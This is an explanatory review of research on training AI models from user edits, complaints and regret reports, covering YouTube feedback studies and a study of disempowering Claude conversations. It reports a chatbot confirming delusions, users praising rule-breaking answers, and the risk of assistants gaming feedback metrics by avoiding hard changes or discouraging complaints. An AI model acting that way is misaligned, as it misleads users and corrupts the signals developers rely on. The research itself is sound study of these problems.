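| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% |
| Clichés | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of detail, inconsistent tense | The remaining 17% |

These edits test two of the signals in Ana's email. Twelve of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs they had not seen before, without knowing which was which, and usually preferred the edited versions to the originals. They ranked the version edited by a writer first 65% of the time and the unedited original last 60% of the time. Versions edited by a language model came in between.

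The size of an edit was a much weaker guide to quality. Writers changed more in paragraphs they had rated poorly, but the correlation was only −0.31. Some of the variation came from differences between writers. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. A developer who compared only the edit counts would wrongly conclude that the first writer had received worse drafts.

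The writers also disagreed about what was wrong. On average, 57% of the text that one writer chose to edit was also chosen by another, but only 23% was chosen for the same fault. One writer marked a phrase about numbers "glaring back" as a cliché, and another deleted it as unnecessary. An assistant could learn from both that the phrase should go, but it would be less clear which other phrases to avoid.

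### Edits that come with reasons

Collecting the reason for an edit before the edit itself can reduce this ambiguity. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which people wrote a short assessment of each language model response, and different people then edited the response to address that assessment. The dataset contains 14,461 edited responses, covering general questions, science, programming and languages other than English. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries contributed to the project.

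The researchers used it to train one model to write criticism and another to edit in response. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the criticism pointed out clear problems. People keep most of the words when they edit, so the model could imitate them fairly well by copying everything. The researchers corrected this with further training that rewarded good edits over bad edits or none.

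On a benchmark of difficult questions, one round of criticism and editing raised a strong model's score from 85.0 to 87.0. Generating many drafts and criticisms raised it to 92.7. An editing model trained without the criticisms scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited responses, although it did better than the others on easy questions. The differences on difficult questions are close to the margin of error, but they fit the evidence from written critiques that giving reasons helps most when the fault is hard to find. In a small test with human judges, the full system improved 16 of 44 responses and made 7 worse.

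The project also produced evidence that edits can be skewed toward deletion. Some editors ignored the criticism and changed whatever they thought needed changing, shortening responses by an average of 122 characters. Edits that followed the criticism lengthened responses to the same requests by an average of 33 characters. The researchers suggest that editors had an incentive to delete because deleting is easier than writing.

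### Complaints in chat logs

People usually can't edit a chatbot's answer, so they reply to it. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted these replies into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rewording the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. They labelled every reply in 109 conversations from the public LMSYS and WildChat collections. More than half of the later replies contained feedback, and very little of it was praise.

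Praise was also a poor guide to good behaviour. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from people who were trying to get the chatbot to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. Rewarding every praised answer would therefore partly train the chatbot to break those rules.

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to the original requests, either from scratch or with the user's complaint as guidance. They then trained two small models on these answers. The table shows the results for WildChat on two benchmarks, MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

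| Answers used for training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.1 | 26.0 | 3.1 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.2 | 28.7 | 6.0 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.4 | 28.0 | 5.8 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.9 | 23.4 | 6.3 | 31.8 |

Complaints helped on the short questions and hurt on the detailed ones. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the request less closely.

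*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan. If a developer trains a model on the original request paired with a vegan recipe, the model could learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to every user with the same request.

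### Why a later study found a benefit

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, also trained on WildChat, with better results. They don't write a new answer. Their method calculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of the old answer if it had seen the user's next message in advance:

signal for a word = log(probability with the next message / probability without it)

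Suppose Ana replies to the draft with "Less formal, please." If this lowers the probability of "Dear" from 60% to 15%, the word's signal is log(0.15/0.60), or about −1.4, and training makes "Dear" less likely in similar emails. "Tom" would be just as likely as before, so its signal would be close to zero. If she instead asks what 27 times 4 is, hardly any probabilities change and the model learns almost nothing.

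The researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations. In one run, these came from the roughly 3% of WildChat conversations with signs of feedback. In another, the researchers chose them at random.

| Test | Before training | Filtered conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
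| Maths and programming (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Filtering explains part of the difference between the studies. When the conversations were chosen at random, most of the gains shrank and the score for maths and programming fell. Liu and colleagues also tried to select complaints, but on the fully labelled conversations their automatic detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it marked as feedback was something else.

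The methods also use complaints differently. Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate a whole new answer, including anything in it that suited only one user. Kleine Buening and colleagues adjusted the words that the complaint made more or less likely. This changes less of the model's behaviour at once, but it doesn't remove the vegan problem, since a request for a vegan recipe would still make "parmesan" less likely.

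The two studies also set different standards for success. Kleine Buening and colleagues compared their model with the same model before training. By that standard, complaints also improved three of the four scores in Liu and colleagues' table, though much of the gain probably came from imitating a stronger model. Liu and colleagues tested whether complaints added anything to the stronger model's own answers, which is a harder standard to meet. The results are therefore compatible. Complaints can improve a model that has no stronger model to learn from, but a developer with access to one may gain more by training on its answers.

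Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. Both the user and the judge were language models. The researchers warn that their method can't tell a sincere complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. This matters because praise in LMSYS was often for rule-breaking.

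### When the judge misses the improvement

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think complaints look less useful than they are because language models usually judge the results. They created 2,000 faulty answers by making four copies of each of 500 good answers and inserting a different kind of error into each copy, for example by deleting a crucial condition from a database command. They then had models revise the answers with and without a comment on the error, and did the same with 1,000 real complaints.

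| Answers revised | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Inserted errors, smaller model | 43% | 78% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked only at cases where the model fixed the error with the comment but missed it without. For inserted errors, a judge that wasn't shown the comment preferred the fixed answer 81% of the time when the smaller model had written it, but only 55% of the time when the larger model had. The judge seemed to have trouble with the same errors that the larger model had missed. For real complaints, it preferred the fixed answer 54% of the time for the smaller model and 34% for the larger one.

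The results for inserted errors are more reliable, because people agreed closely with the automatic check of whether an inserted error was gone but only slightly with the check on real complaints. A real complaint may also express a wish that wasn't in the original request, and a judge who sees only the request then has no reason to prefer the revised answer. Liu and colleagues' results fit this. For LMSYS, their scoring program rated the answer that used the complaint above one written from scratch 19% of the time when given only the request, and 48% when also given the complaint.

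Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of single answers but did not train a model on them. Their results show that complaints contain information a model lacks, though it is still unclear how much of that information would help with other people's requests.

### What the logs leave out

A log of edits contains only the problems that someone noticed and thought worth fixing. Suppose an assistant writes 100 emails for Ana:

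| What happens | Emails | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is good and she sends it | 40 | No edit |
| It has a small fault and she changes ten words | 30 | A cost of 10 |
| It has an error she doesn't notice | 10 | No edit |
| It is hopeless, so she closes it and writes her own | 20 | Nothing |

The log contains 80 emails, with an average of 3.75 words changed in each. If each of the 20 hopeless drafts missing from the log would have taken 60 changes to rewrite, the average for all 100 would be 15, so the log makes the assistant look four times better than it is. A fifth of the drafts recorded as acceptable contain an error.

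People do abandon drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials at real clinics, staff used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those. Researchers can also deliberately exclude the best and worst responses. For *HelpSteer3*'s editing stage, Wang and colleagues left out responses that most assessors had found perfect, because they needed no edit, and those that most had found not helpful at all, because they needed a complete rewrite.

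An unedited text is weak evidence of approval, as is a person's silence while supervising a robot. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked people to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The edits were much rarer and smaller than expected. Some paragraphs may have been accurate from the start, but according to the paper's title, AI assistance distorted how others perceived the writers' opinions. If a writer left a misleading paragraph unedited, CIPHER would have stored its guess about that writer as correct.

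*When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) examines what happens when users are more likely to correct some kinds of errors than others. One remedy is *importance weighting*, which gives more weight to errors that users rarely correct. If Ana corrects 80% of stiff greetings but only 20% of wrong dates, each corrected greeting would count 1.25 times and each corrected date five times. The developer would need to find out these rates, perhaps by having someone carefully check a sample of emails. Weighting can't recover errors that nobody corrects.

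Training on such a log can make the problem worse. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, describes retraining its model Composer on real users' behaviour in a cycle that takes about five hours. In one test, the assistant's changes to users' code survived 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These results from real use are encouraging, but an assistant could also improve both figures by avoiding difficult changes, and the log would not record the changes it could have made.

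### Values or style?

Most of the edits in these studies concern style. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that 70% of the writers' edits, excluding deletions, preserved the text's meaning, though they admit their dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. Every preference in Gao and colleagues' simulation was about style or format, and Misra and colleagues used the same tasks.

However, the researchers' choice of tasks probably explains much of this. Professional writers improving somebody else's story have no stake in what happens in it, and the seven categories gave them few ways to object to its content. Ana's draft, by contrast, made a claim about a real colleague in her name. Edits to texts like hers are more likely to reveal what people object to, but they also include changes that have nothing to do with the assistant's behaviour. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits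 to AI-written medical notes, warns against treating all such edits as correct examples to learn from. A doctor might add something the patient mentioned on the way out, which the assistant could not have known.

The effort a person puts into an edit is some evidence of how much they care about the change. If Ana makes an edit, she must have thought the improvement was worth at least the work it took, so a long edit shows that she cared a fair amount. A short edit doesn't show that she cared little, because she would have deleted "because of Priya" whether it mildly embarrassed or horrified her.

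A developer could learn more by checking when a user repeats an edit. If she removes blame from both formal and informal emails, long and short, even when that means rewriting a paragraph, style is an unlikely explanation. The assistant could also ask her after the edit whether she would rather have sent no email than the original draft, because the edit itself shows only that she preferred her own version.

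## Regret reported by users of deployed systems

Users can sometimes fix a system's output before they use it, but they often discover a problem only after they have watched the video, sent the message or followed the advice. Two large collections record what some of them said afterwards. In one, volunteers reported YouTube videos they regretted watching. In the other, researchers searched conversations with a chatbot for signs that users had been harmed.

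### Videos that people wished they had not seen

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes a browser extension that let people report videos to Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them filed a total of 3,362 reports. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that people could decide for themselves what counted as a bad experience.

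Research assistants reviewed about a third of the reports. Mozilla estimated from these that about 12% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under YouTube's own rules. Most of the reported videos were therefore acceptable under the rules, so the reports contained information that enforcing the rules would miss.

A user who reports a YouTube video as a regret compares watching it with never having seen it, so the report comes closer to showing that the video had negative value than a choice between two videos does. However, not every report expresses felt regret, because a user may be annoyed with YouTube for recommending a video without blaming herself for watching it.

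Mozilla blamed the recommendation algorithm. The better evidence for this is that volunteers reported 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla also cited the fact that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos, but that share proves little, since recommendations account for at least 70% of viewing time according to a YouTube estimate that Mozilla itself cites.

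Only 4% of the people who installed the extension filed a report. Mozilla had campaigned since 2019 for YouTube to reveal more about its recommendations, so the volunteers were probably more alert to bad ones than most viewers. Mozilla warns that the results may not apply to other users.

The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to complain. In countries where English is not the main language, volunteers reported 17.5 of every 10,000 videos, compared with 11.0 in English-speaking countries. Mozilla thinks YouTube has a bigger problem in other languages, but accepts that cultural differences in reporting could explain the gap.

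### Asking YouTube to stop

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) tested whether YouTube responds when people reject a video. A new version of Mozilla's extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to groups, which determined which of four messages the button sent to YouTube. In the control group, the button sent nothing.

Mozilla's chapter on this experiment, *Meager and inadequate*, counts a later recommendation as bad if it is too similar to a video the person rejected. Research assistants judged more than 44,000 pairs of videos, and Mozilla used their judgements to estimate how many bad recommendations each message prevented.

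| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

These figures compare the buttons but don't show how often a typical viewer sees unwanted videos, because the researchers chose many of the pairs using a program that predicted similarity. They also used the program to estimate that about 2.3% of all pairs in the control group were bad.

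In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, a YouTube spokeswoman objected that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work, and she warned of echo chambers. The objection has some merit, because a person who rejects one clip of a news presenter may dislike the clip, the presenter or the whole subject, and one press of the dislike button doesn't reveal which. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, concedes that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress a topic permanently.

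"Don't recommend channel" is much less ambiguous, but it didn't always work either. The rejected channel supplied about 0.4% of later recommendations in the control group and about 0.1% after people had asked YouTube to stop recommending it. Some people may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) got a very different result for "Not interested" in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They created simulated users who each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as politics from a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint, and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of those recommendations from the homepage and worked better than any other button.

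The two results are compatible. The simulated users only pressed the button, repeatedly and always about the same topic. Mozilla's volunteers who rejected any videos rejected only five on average, and may have kept watching similar ones. Mozilla also counted the recommendations that appear beside a video while it plays, and Liu, Wu and Resnick found that none of the buttons had much effect on those.

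YouTube therefore seems to respond more to persistent complaints than to occasional ones. TikTok may be similar. Researchers who tested its "Not Interested" button told Northeastern Global News (2026) that it worked better than swiping past a video, but that unwanted content returned when they stopped pressing it. A person who sees no change after one or two presses might reasonably stop using the button, and the developer would lose their feedback.

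### What people watch and what they endorse

People don't report most of the things they would rather not have watched. Researchers can look for the rest by comparing what people do with what they say they want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) made this comparison for Americans aged 18 to 24, using a mock news feed. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, considered unreliable.

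Of the 38 people who otherwise qualified, 34 showed a gap of this kind. The researchers excluded the other four and based their results on 20 of the 34. The researchers asked each participant to put together a feed for an imaginary person. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds' sources were more reliable.

Having participants choose for somebody else was meant to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, but it also changed the question, since a person might recommend serious news to a stranger and still want gossip for herself. Participants blamed the gap on the algorithm, which is a more comfortable explanation than their own lack of interest in serious news. Developers make a normative assumption whether they treat the reflective answer as the true one or rely on clicks.

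Behaviour can also fail to show what people like. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which surveys revealed interests that viewing time, likes and shares had missed. Using surveys only to identify popular videos to remove would therefore be a mistake.

### Conversations with Claude

Regret about a video usually concerns wasted time or a brief unpleasant experience. Chatbots can do more serious harm, because people also ask them whether to leave a partner or what to write to an estranged parent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

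The researchers call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. They could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody valued, so they mainly measured the *potential* for these distortions. For example, a conversation has potential for action distortion if the user lets Claude make personal decisions for her, even if those decisions turn out to suit her.

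A language model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for disempowerment potential on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". Where it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, which the researchers call *actualised* disempowerment. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's summary of the study.

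| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

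The last figure for actions is slightly higher than the one beside it because it includes conversations with moderate potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Most users actively sought Claude's judgment, asking whether they were in the wrong or what to text and when, and they usually accepted the answer. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent romantic interests, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or helped them write. Many regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

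Some of these messages led to rejection or a worse argument, so outcome bias may have contributed to the regret. But the complaint "It wasn't me" means that the message didn't express what the sender wanted to say, which could be true even if it had got her the reply she hoped for. A developer could learn more about her values from this complaint than from her disappointment at being turned down.

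### Approval before and after

Users can give Claude's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that included this feedback, and compared the share of thumbs-up with the average.

| Kind of distortion | Approval when potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs that it happened |
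|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The actualised value judgements in this table must come from the feedback collection, since the researchers found none in the December sample.

The low approval in the last two rows partly follows from how the researchers identified the cases, so it doesn't by itself show that people turn against Claude's advice once they have acted on it. Often the only sign in a transcript that someone has acted against her values is that she says so. Many of the conversations in those rows therefore contained regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low approval to this regret.

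The reverse applies to false beliefs, because the signs that somebody had adopted one included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which naturally go with a thumbs-up. The ratings don't show how approval changes when people act, because nobody followed the same users over time. To learn this, researchers would also need to hear from people who sent a message Claude had written and were happy with the result.

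The first column doesn't have this problem, and its result is more worrying for a developer who trains on approval. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people will prefer. They wrote 360 artificial requests that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the full set. Training on the model's predictions would therefore do little to discourage such answers, at least for requests like these.

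### Regrets that never reach the developer

The study could detect regret only if the user voiced it in the same conversation. Someone who later regretted sending a message might complain in a new conversation, tell a friend, or stop using Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures probably understate how often harm occurs.

Missing regrets can also make a worse assistant look better. Suppose two assistants each write messages for 1,000 people.

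| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| People who regret sending the message | 100 | 200 |
| Share of these who return to say so | 20% | 5% |
| Regrets in the log | 20 | 10 |

One assistant could easily cause twice as much regret as another but have half as many complaints in its log if people who had a very bad experience were the least likely to come back.

Product design also affects how much feedback users give. In Mozilla's experiment, people who had the "Stop Recommending" button gave about twice as much feedback as those who had only YouTube's own controls. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates per 1,000 videos watched were 50 with the button and 23 without it. In Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey of 300 American YouTube users, 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) reports that only about 29% of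 users in a dataset from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou gave negative feedback on any video, although people there typically watch thousands.

People who have been deceived may not report regret. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, even after ending relationships or losing money. Unlike the shoppers in the RLHS experiment, they may never find out that what they believed, such as a conspiracy against them, was false. Their approval is evidence that they liked the conversation, but a developer would have to check Claude's claims to find out whether it had misled them.

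The cases that the researchers did find are also somewhat doubtful, because a language model judged the transcripts. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-point scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it except where people had chosen "severe". The researchers used illustrative rather than exact quotations to protect users' privacy, and they noticed that the model's summaries were not always faithful to the conversations.

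Changes over time are particularly hard to interpret. Moderate and severe potential became more common in the feedback collection during 2025. Claude may have become more willing to give such answers, or users more willing to confide in it. People may also have sent less feedback about simple mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback.

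### Using the signal

A developer could start by asking users whether they have regrets instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose each assistant in the example contacted 200 randomly chosen users two weeks later. If everyone answered honestly, about 20 of A's users and 40 of B's would express regret, and the developer would see that B was worse. Sharma and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants occasionally check in with users.

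Asking "Do you regret sending it?" encourages people to judge the message by the reply they got. It would be more useful to ask whether the message said what they meant, and whether they would send it again without knowing how the other person would react. The developer should also ask people who seem content, to learn which kinds of help to keep.

Developers can still use unprompted complaints to decide what to test. The regrets about scripted messages, for example, suggest an experiment with users who ask for a message to a partner. Claude would give half of them a finished text and ask the other half what they want to say before writing. If the second group later felt that their messages were more their own, the developer would have evidence for changing Claude's behaviour that didn't depend on who chose to complain.

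Training an assistant to reduce the number of regrets in the log would be much riskier. The assistant could lower that number by hiding the alternatives, as Armstrong warned, by convincing people that the other person was to blame, or by making them reluctant to return.

*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* proposes a more limited use for recommender systems. It applies *conformal risk control*, a statistical method for keeping the average rate of some error below a chosen limit, to videos that people reject or report. The limit covers only what people report, so if viewers report one unwanted video in ten, a limit of 1 reported video in 1,000 would still allow up to 1 unwanted video in 100.

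Developers can also ask for people's considered views before there is anything to regret. *Compass* (2026) describes a system that invites people to reflect on videos as they scroll and uses their answers to rearrange the feed. In a study with 15 participants, people using it spent 59% of their viewing time on the kinds of content they had said they wanted more of, compared with 21% for people who set their preferences separately. They also felt significantly more in control of the feed. They rated their time as slightly better spent, but that difference could have been due to chance because the study was so small.
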